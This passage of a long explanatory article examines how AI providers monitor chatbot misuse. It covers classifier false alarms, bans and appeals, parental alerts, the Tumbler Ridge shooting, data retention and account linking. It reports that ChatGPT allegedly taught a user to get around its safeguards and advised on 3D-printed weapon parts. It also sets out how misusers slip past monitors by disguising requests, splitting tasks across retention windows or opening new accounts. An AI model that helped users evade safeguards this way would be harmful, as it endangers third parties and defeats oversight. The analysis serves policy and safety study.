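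How much a false flag matters depends on what follows. If ChatGPT answers with a little more care, the person may never notice. Morrin and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive or rigid, and that people may leave as a result. They are also wary of abrupt refusals. Research on psychotherapy links badly handled endings to worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve while someone stays in contact with them. These findings are a reason to test refusals before assuming they are safe, though they don't prove that a chatbot's refusal does damage.

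The researchers would therefore study users as well as their transcripts. After a conversation, volunteers could report how certain they feel of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue, and later how they slept. With consent, researchers could link donated transcripts to later hospital admissions or self-harm. That would show which patterns in a chat history precede harm, which neither the Raine complaint nor the Brooks transcripts can establish because each covers a single case.

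Until then, a provider that reads people's private conversations for signs of illness is acting on guesses. The woman with the dog may be in danger, or she may have felt low on Monday and then, on Wednesday, found a flat that doesn't allow pets. Asking how she is would do little harm in either case, but it would be much harder to justify restricting her account or contacting someone else because of those two conversations.

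## False alarms, human review and the decision to act

A false alarm does the most damage when a provider acts on it by banning the user, which can cut them off from their work, or by reporting them to the police, which can bring officers to their door.

### One false flag per thousand messages

Suppose a service has one million accounts, and each sends 200 messages a month. One hundred accounts belong to misusers, and 40 of each misuser's 200 messages are harmful. The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. It flags only 5% of harmful ones because the misusers disguise their requests. These numbers are invented.

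If *f* is the chance of a false flag on one message and *n* is the number of messages, the chance that a harmless account gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

because (1 − f)ⁿ is the chance that every message passes. With *f* = 0.001 and *n* = 200, the result is about 18%. A misuser escapes only if all 40 harmful messages and all 160 harmless ones pass, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.999¹⁶⁰, or about 11%.

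The provider can wait for more flags before it acts on an account.

| Flags required | Misusers caught, out of 100 | Innocent accounts caught | Share of caught accounts that are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 181,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 17,500 | 1 in 270 |
| 3 | 37 | 1,100 | 1 in 32 |
| 4 | 17 | 55 | 1 in 4 |

Requiring three flags instead of one removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but it also misses more than half of the misusers that one flag would catch. At ten minutes per account, it cuts review time from about 30,000 hours to about 195.

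The right row depends on the harm. A provider can wait for a fourth flag before acting on spam, since another week of spam does little damage, but not before acting on requests for a nerve agent. If a single flag only sends the message to a stronger classifier, as in Anthropic's weapons screening, 181,000 false alarms may be tolerable.

### Heavy users, novelists and security researchers

The formula penalises heavy users. An innocent user who sends 2,000 messages a month has an 86% chance of at least one false flag. The chance of three or more is about 32%, nearly 300 times the 0.11% chance for someone who sends 200.

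Dividing the number of flags by the number of messages would remove this penalty for heavy use, but it would let people hide misuse among many harmless requests. It could also miss someone whose distress and use of the service grow together, as the complaint in the Raine case describes.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but false alarms cluster among people who keep returning to the same subject. A novelist may spend months writing about the same murderer, and a security researcher may paste in malicious code every working day.

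Suppose 1% of the accounts belong to novelists and researchers like these, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their messages. To keep its overall error rate at 0.1%, it must flag only about 0.08% of everyone else's harmless messages. About 7,650 of the 10,000 novelists and researchers would then get at least three false flags, along with about 600 other innocent users. The total number of innocent users with at least three false flags rises from 1,100 to about 8,250, although the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. The number with at least one falls from 181,000 to about 158,000, because more of the flags go to the same people.

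A provider that checks only its error rate per message would not notice any of this. It could compare each account with its own past, as Cloudflare does with spending, so that a novelist's tenth violent chapter no longer stands out. But if someone had misused the service from the first day, the comparison would treat that misuse as normal.

Misusers' messages are not independent either. Someone who finds a disguise that works will probably reuse it, so all 40 of their harmful messages may pass, while a clumsier misuser may collect a dozen flags. The figure of 37 misusers caught by the three-flag rule could therefore be much too high or much too low.

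### From an automated flag to a ban

Human reviewers are supposed to separate the novelist from the misuser. In April 2026 OpenAI described how it handles possible violence on ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists.
2. A trained reviewer examines the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time.
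3. The reviewer dismisses the case or gives it low priority, finds that the user broke the rules, or passes it on for closer review.
4. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.
5. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision.
6. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

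Banning a user and reporting them to the police are independent decisions, and most bans never involve anyone outside the company. A ban requires only that the user broke a rule, while a police report requires predicting what the person will do, which is much harder to determine from a chat history.

The account's history helps a reviewer clear the novelist, whose earlier conversations contain chapters, characters and arguments about the plot. It helps less when the account is new or the user doesn't explain their reasons.

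Review can remove many false alarms without making the remaining bans reliable, especially when reviewers are given a poor set of cases. Suppose reviewers clear 95% of innocent accounts and confirm 90% of misusers. If they review the accounts with three flags, and errors are independent as originally assumed, they will ban about 33 misusers and 57 innocent people. If they review everyone with one flag, they will ban 80 misusers and about 9,000 innocent people.

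OpenAI has not published how many flags its reviewers see, how long they spend on each or how often they agree with each other. It limits their access to user information and has them work in secure systems, because every false alarm means a stranger reads an innocent person's private conversations.

### What appeals reveal about mistaken bans

Microsoft normally gives an Azure customer a chance to explain before it withdraws access, while ChatGPT users usually explain after they are banned. Claude users also appeal after a ban, and must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*.

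Anthropic publishes the number of successful appeals. The table gives figures for early 2026, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and for the previous half-year. The earlier number of bans also comes from Anthropic. The earlier appeal figures come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on a programming site that quotes the company's January report.

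| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. More of the bans may have been mistakes, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse them. Anthropic gives no reason for either change.

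The bottom row probably understates the share of bans that were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed and an innocent person may just move to another chatbot. Assuming that 10.6% of all bans were mistakes would probably overstate it, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The figures also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and for other breaches of the terms of service, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of misuse monitoring.

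An appeal can't restore the days a user loses while waiting for a decision. The article on Anthropic's bans notes that a whole company can lose access at once. If one employee at a company of 5,000 breaks the rules, banning the company's account also cuts off the other 4,999 employees.

In the European Union, users have some rights that don't depend on a provider's goodwill. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they can challenge certain moderation decisions through an internal complaint and through an out-of-court dispute service. The dispute service lets someone outside the company examine the decision, which an appeal to the same safeguards team does not.

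### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI may contact someone close to a suicidal user rather than ban the user, since a ban is unlikely to help. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's but not read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, the parent may get an email, text message or phone notification.

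OpenAI later widened the system. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents* that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts if their child broke the rules on violence and lost access to ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI announced additional notices about eating disorders.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, such as a friend or relative. The feature becomes active only if the contact accepts an invitation within a week. If a monitor later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm has come up and encouraging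 them to check in. The message does not quote the chat.

The design limits the damage of a false alarm because the user chooses the contact in advance, knows that a message may be sent and can remove the contact at any time. If the user was writing a song about a suicide, a friend's phone call may be embarrassing but will probably do no harm. A notice to a parent is riskier because the teenager may not have chosen the arrangement and may have been writing about trouble at home.

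These notices also depend on someone having linked an account or accepted an invitation before the crisis. The trusted contact feature covers self-harm but not threats to others, so it would not alert a friend about a user who was planning to attack a school.

### Testing whether the alerts arrive

Two groups tested the parental alerts in the autumn of 2026 by posing as teenagers. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. No alerts arrived for these accounts, only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute, which belongs to the non-profit Common Sense Media, concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

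If so, the parents of a girl who mentions suicide for the first time on a new account would receive no alert. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

The other test contradicts part of this explanation. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign and research group, created four accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. It linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. Researchers then asked the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for every question. The questions covered suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse.

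The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days. An alert therefore doesn't always require weeks of history, but history could still make one more likely. With only four accounts, the difference between countries may be due to chance.

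The result looks worse when one counts alerts per message than when one counts families alerted. The center's announcement, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026), states that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, and it did send only three alerts for 120 opening questions and a long series of follow-ups. But a parent needs to hear about a crisis only once, and by that measure the system alerted two families out of four. That is still a poor rate for parents who believe that no alert means nothing is wrong.

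Nobody outside OpenAI can tell at which stage the missing alerts were stopped. The classifier may have missed the messages, or a reviewer may have read them and decided they did not warrant a warning. A reviewer who saw 30 unconnected questions on very serious subjects might have suspected a test. None of the four parents received an alert about eating disorders, but the institute's testers had received one a month earlier, so the system can send alerts on that subject.

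Neither group measured false alarms, so a system that alerted every parent within a minute would pass both tests. To measure them, testers would need to set up accounts for teenagers who write dark poetry or revise for a biology exam, then count how many of their parents received alerts.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher, injured about two dozen others and killed herself.

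OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its automated system had flagged the account for what one of the later lawsuits calls "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). She had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (*OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*). About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and management decided against it.

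OpenAI confirmed much of this after the attack. In a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February, its vice president for global policy wrote that human reviewers had considered both banning the account and referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

Van Rootselaar had meanwhile opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the police released her name. It then gave the details to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack.

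O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria to allow for the possibility that a user might pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts would help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

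In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Families of seven victims sued the company that month. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September, and the province filed its own suit in California later that month (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

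The dispute is partly about who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police. In the new complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. No court has yet settled the question.

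Later reports describe more of the conversations. In September an American journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). In November Joveski (2026) covered a further allegation, that ChatGPT had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack (*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

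### What detection achieved and what the referral rule did

In June 2025, monitoring software flagged one worrying account among hundreds of millions, almost eight months before the attack. Reviewers took the flag seriously enough to close the account. It isn't clear whether a single message, a run of messages or the account's wider behaviour triggered the flag, but a better classifier would have made no difference at this stage, because people who could act on the evidence already had it.

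OpenAI then assessed the account under a rule that required violence to be credible and imminent. The violence was not literally imminent, since the attack was eight months away. An imminence test works when a provider finds someone on the way to a school with a gun. It works much less well for a plan that develops slowly, because by the time the danger is imminent, the provider may have banned the user and stopped watching. OpenAI's rule still includes the word "imminent", but the company has changed how much detail it expects before it considers the danger imminent.

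OpenAI's change to its criteria may have come before the attack. In a letter written 16 days after it, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" earlier. If the looser rule was in force by the winter, OpenAI could have applied it to cases it had closed under the old one. O'Leary does not mention any such review. A company that changes its threshold can rerun old decisions if it still has the records, and it could start with the accounts that came closest to a referral.

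Detection failed after the ban. OpenAI did not link the second account to the first, and it says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting. If Van Rootselaar continued to write about violence there, as recent reports suggest, the content alone might have brought the account to a reviewer's attention. Either no monitor flagged it, or nobody who saw a flag realised what it meant. The ban may have made detection harder, because her new account had no history to count against her.

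No one can know whether a call in June would have prevented the attack. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) notes that police had dealt with her before, so they could have combined OpenAI's evidence with their own. If they had visited her then, eight months before the attack, they might have found reason to act, or they might have found a teenager who said it was all fiction.

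The newer notices would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI introduced parental controls three months after the ban and trusted contacts almost a year after it. Even now, a notice to her mother would require a linked teenage account.

### The case against easier referral

Reviewers in June 2025 had to choose among all the users who had written messages similar to the attacker's, most of whom have never hurt anyone and will never appear in a lawsuit. That was harder than it seems after the massacre, when the attacker's earlier conversations look like an unmistakable warning.

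Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year 10,000 of a service's billion users write about shootings in a way that alarms a reviewer, and that ten of them later attack someone. A rule that reports all 10,000 to the police would include those ten and 9,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. Some of the resulting police visits would go badly, particularly when armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis. With a thousand tips for every real attacker, the police might also give each tip very little time.

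Easier referral could also drive away the people a provider most wants to keep talking. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might pass threats to the police, and the angry reaction became the headline of Al-Sibai's article, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Someone with violent thoughts who fears being reported can download an open model and run it at home, where nobody will be monitoring the conversation. ChatGPT then has no chance to calm the person down or suggest help.

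OpenAI made a similar privacy argument about self-harm. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that, in the same 2025 policy, the company said it was not referring such cases to the police because of the "uniquely private" nature of the conversations. The case for keeping conversations private is weaker when other people are in danger, because they have not agreed to the risk and can't protect themselves from a threat they don't know about.

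In a statement quoted by MobileSyrup (2026), Kwon defended the existing approach, saying that automated systems leave the hardest decisions to people, who follow fixed standards so that little depends on personal discretion. Such standards protect users from an overcautious reviewer who would report them for writing horror fiction. But they can also stop a reviewer from acting on a well-founded worry, which is what the plaintiffs say happened in this case.

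Supporters of easier referral can reply that a report need not lead to an arrest. The police could begin by checking whether the person owns guns or has threatened anyone before, which a provider can't do, and an innocent user might never learn of the check. On this view, OpenAI was badly placed to judge whether a user was dangerous, but had to do so under its threshold. A lower threshold would leave that judgement to the police, who have more evidence. How well that works depends on whether the police treat a tip as a reason to check or as proof of danger.

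Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting companies choose the threshold. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal duty to report threats would limit that choice, but legislators would face the same 10,000 files, and companies afraid of a fine would be tempted to report too much.

Three figures would help to settle the argument: how many users OpenAI refers to the police, how many of them the police consider dangerous after checking, and how many users banned without a referral go on to hurt someone. O'Leary's letter promised that OpenAI would work on transparency about its reports to the police. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material and 28 emergency requests from governments for data.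 It does not give the number of people OpenAI reported to the police over threats of violence.

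## Stored records, linked accounts and privacy

Monitoring behaviour over time requires keeping records after a conversation ends, and a way to tell whether two conversations come from the same person. In 2026 the need to keep records led to a dispute between AI companies and some of their largest customers. Linking records to a person is a harder technical problem, because anyone can open another account.

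### What zero data retention leaves behind

OpenAI normally keeps abuse monitoring logs of its business traffic for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier results. If a customer has approval for zero data retention, OpenAI leaves the text out of the logs. It still keeps billing information, usage statistics and other account data, which it classes separately from customer content. A spending monitor like Cloudflare's could therefore still work, but a monitor that compares the wording of requests would have no stored text to compare.

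Zero data retention has other limits. Anthropic's version for its programming agent, Claude Code, allows exceptions "to comply with law or combat misuse". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether a provider keeps logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and answers.

Zero data retention is for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's free and personal plans. Anthropic also stores its consumers' conversations, so most people who use a chatbot at home never had this protection.

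### Thirty days of storage for Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. Businesses with zero data retention could keep it for older Claude models but had to turn storage on to use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now also applies to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

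By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many customers in regulated industries couldn't accept this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a firm that let Anthropic hold its data would have to notify its customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some firms also handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Anthropic writes that customers generally understood the reason for storage and saw the value of having a person check flags, but many needed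 that person to be one of their own staff.

The case for storing data for exactly 30 days is weak. Anthropic argues that it needs to keep data for a meaningful period but, as Help Net Security points out, doesn't explain why that period should be 30 days. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in August that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. That would suit a shorter period, but a longer one is more useful for investigating activity after it has been detected. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign, and investigators can't trace requests that the company has already deleted.

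A patient attacker can outlast any retention period. If records are kept for 30 days, someone who asks for one part of a harmful task every five weeks never has two parts in storage at once. A provider could keep a shorter record for longer, such as Magnet's list of what each user has obtained, but this would also keep honest users on record for longer.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. With all its options turned on, the system works as follows:

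1. Claude answers a request, and the prompt and answer go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who has access.
2. An automated system reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using a stolen login.
3. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case and makes it available to the customer's security team.
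4. The team investigates and decides what to do. Nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to get the evidence from the customer's own records. The monitoring also covers AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon's Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself and the data stays in its environment.

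A stolen login shows why monitoring behaviour over time needs stored traffic. The thief's requests arrive under a trusted customer's name and can look ordinary one at a time, but they may look very odd compared with what the real employee did last week. Pogorelec also cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials between sessions. Screening each request separately does not carry information from one session to the next.

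Leaving the review to customers settles who may read a bank's documents, but customers then have to staff the alert queue, and some will do it badly. A more serious problem is that a flag is of little use if it goes to the person responsible for the misuse. A bank's security team will probably act on evidence that an employee is building malware, but the Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles would have thrown the report away. Limiting the arrangement to organisations that Anthropic considers eligible reduces this risk, although a reputable company can still have a dishonest department.

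Anthropic opened the system as a public beta in late November. Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026) reported on 24 November that the first customers had it. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come.

In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models for their own internal business applications with zero data retention. Its live classifiers still check that traffic, but it has no stored text to analyse for patterns. Anthropic had justified 30-day storage by saying that checking each interaction separately was insufficient for these models, so it has accepted, at least temporarily, the risk of relying on such checks for some customers. For everyone else, 30-day storage remains the default, despite CX Today's headline.

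### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, thirteen days before Anthropic. It described the system as a way to look for patterns while keeping zero data retention, and said that some recent models had required customers to let their provider store sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit.

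The two systems are much alike. The customer's text stays in storage that the customer controls, and automated software examines related interactions together. When the software detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff still can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it for an appeal.

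That signal is an important difference, because Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go to the customer and mentions no equivalent signal to Anthropic. Even if a customer ignored every severe alert about cyber attacks, OpenAI would learn that the account keeps triggering them. However, it would have to act on a label without being able to check it.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, describes OpenAI's technical guide in more detail. The system stores an interaction if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage. The records expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy of them.

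A system that stores only some of the traffic may miss exactly the requests that look harmless. Suppose the classifier refers none of the hotel reviewer's forty requests, and the sampling rule stores one request in 20 at random. This rate is invented. On average the system would store two of the reviews, and the chance that it stores at least two is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.60

or 60%. For a harmful task split into three harmless-looking parts, the chance of storing at least two parts is only 0.7%, and the chance of storing all three is one in 8,000. Sampling can therefore pick up harm that consists of repetition, but it is poor at catching a split task. If the classifier also refers borderline requests, the system will store more of the parts.

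OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to Convective, and its documentation now lists the system as an option for customers who meet its technical requirements. Neither company gave a detection rate in its announcement, so customers can't tell how much misuse the new monitoring finds that screening single requests would miss.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, with written notice. The last two rows of the table show its two alternatives.

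| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Customer's cloud account | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Software only, unless the law requires human review |
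| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Safety Retention applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer who chose OpenAI to avoid Anthropic's rule could therefore be subject to a similar one.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer. He thinks OpenAI's design is workable and expects verifying alerts to be the main difficulty.

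### Telling that two accounts belong to one person

Stored records are useful only if the provider can sort them by user. Logins make this possible until a user opens a second account, as the attacker in the Tumbler Ridge case did after her ban. The provider then has to look for something the accounts share.

| Link | How a misuser avoids it | Whom it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Uses prepaid or stolen cards, or free accounts | Relatives or colleagues who share a card |
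| Device | Uses a fresh browser profile, a virtual machine or a rented server | People who share a family or library computer |
| Network address | Connects through a VPN or someone else's home connection | Students on one campus, or phone users whose carrier gives many of them the same address |
| Verified identity | Borrows, buys or steals someone's documents | Few people, though it shuts out those without documents |

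Even a fairly accurate method of linking accounts produces many false matches, because the provider has to compare so many pairs. Suppose it has banned 1,000 accounts and wants to know which of a million new accounts belong to the same people. It has a billion pairs to compare. If the method wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 10,000, it produces about 100,000 false matches.

Requiring a second link with the same error rate would cut the number to ten if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't. For example, two sisters may share a laptop, a home connection and their mother's credit card, so if the provider bans one of them, all three links point to the other.

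Investigators therefore also use behavioural evidence, such as the timing of requests in the copying campaigns against Claude. Accounts that send almost the same prompt within seconds of each other are unlikely to belong to one family. But this works best for large operations. One person who opens a second account on a different phone, pays with a different card and waits a week leaves little evidence linking the two accounts.

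Verified identity is the strongest way to link accounts, and also the most intrusive. The provider must collect passports or other documents from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and a thief who steals those documents can use them elsewhere. Asking only suspicious customers for proof, as Anthropic may do, means collecting fewer documents, but the provider has to notice the account first. A determined group can also pay someone to lend their identity.

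When a reseller or app serves many users through one account, the provider has to tell those users apart as well as link related accounts. Anonymous user IDs, like those Azure's abuse tool uses, are little help with this, because a reseller that disguises its customers won't send accurate ones.

Customer-held storage also makes it harder to link incidents across organisations. If one group has stolen logins at three banks, each bank holds part of the evidence under its own keys. Someone has to combine information from all three to find the connection, and the category and severity of each incident might not be enough to reveal it.

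### Other providers and downloaded models

Even perfect account linking would cover only one company's service, so a user could still split a task between providers or move to a competitor after a ban. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests a central system through which developers could warn each other about such users. AI companies already share details of some operations they have banned, but usually after an investigation. Sharing suspicions earlier would catch more people who switch, but would also spread one company's mistakes to the others.

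A downloaded model sends no data to its developer. The user can run it at home, remove its safeguards and keep or delete the conversations. An attacker can also use it alongside a provider's stronger model, as in the tests by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues. As downloadable models improve, the attacker needs the provider's model less, so the provider has less activity to monitor.

de Mello Barreto adds that companies could move in this direction themselves, by running models on users' devices or by developing homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Either would protect users from a prying provider and would put misuse out of its reach as well.

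### Breaches, inferences and staff access

The simplest objection to storage is that someone may steal the records. Under a 30-day rule, a firm that sends 10,000 requests a day would have 300,000 exchanges stored at any time, and these might include merger plans or patients' symptoms. Deleting them on schedule limits the loss to a month of records, and keeping each firm's text in its own account prevents one break-in at the AI company from exposing every customer. The records' safety then depends on the customer's own security. A large bank may guard them better than an AI company would, but a small clinic may not.

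A long record also reveals things that no single message does. Someone might ask about a missed period and, a few weeks later, about clinics in a neighbouring state, which together suggest that they are seeking an abortion. Linking accounts makes such inferences easier, and it overrides some people's deliberate choice to keep their accounts separate. A woman asking about leaving a violent husband, for example, has good reason not to use the same account as her family.

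Limiting monitoring to serious misuse, such as cyber attacks and weapons, partly protects privacy because there is no reason to report anything about pregnancy or marriage. But the text is still stored, and a company or government can widen the purpose later. De Mello Barreto proposes writing the limits into law, with automatic deletion, a ban on using the data for lesser offences, and independent boards to check whether the monitoring is gradually expanding.

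People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking things they are entitled to ask. The headline figure in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a frightened user is unlikely to work out the odds. Nobody can count the questions people decide not to ask, so a comparison of the two kinds of monitoring can easily leave this harm out.

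Technical barriers can reassure people about a provider's staff in a way that a written policy can't. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali for the computing association USENIX, proposes confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation then lets an outsider check which software is running there. Together they could let a monitor read conversations that employees can't. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Employees who can't read a conversation can't discover that the monitor misread it unless the user shares it with them.

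Letting a business keep its own conversation records protects it from its AI provider, but it protects the employee who typed the prompt less. Someone who asked Claude about depression on a work account might rather have the conversation read by a stranger at Anthropic than by their employer's security team.

### Retention and compulsory monitoring in law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, notes that OpenAI does not define its exception for safety in detail, and that a regulator could ask OpenAI to justify its 30-day default. "Safety" alone would probably be a weak justification. A provider would have a stronger argument if it could show how many cases it finds with four weeks of records that it would have missed with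 three.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, which could matter for automatic bans. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, but it is less settled which AI services count as intermediaries.

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits a company's access to its users' communications. De Mello Barreto explains that companies can still monitor for misuse under its exceptions for user consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of the provider's own rights and property. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies for consent, though critics question whether that is enough. The Act also permits a provider to tell the authorities about an immediate danger of death or serious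 injury, but does not require it to.

Child abuse material is different because a provider that finds it must report it, though the provider doesn't have to look for it. Courts have relied on this distinction when users argued that the reports violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. As one appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A company that chooses to search is a private party, but the protection could apply if the government ordered the search.

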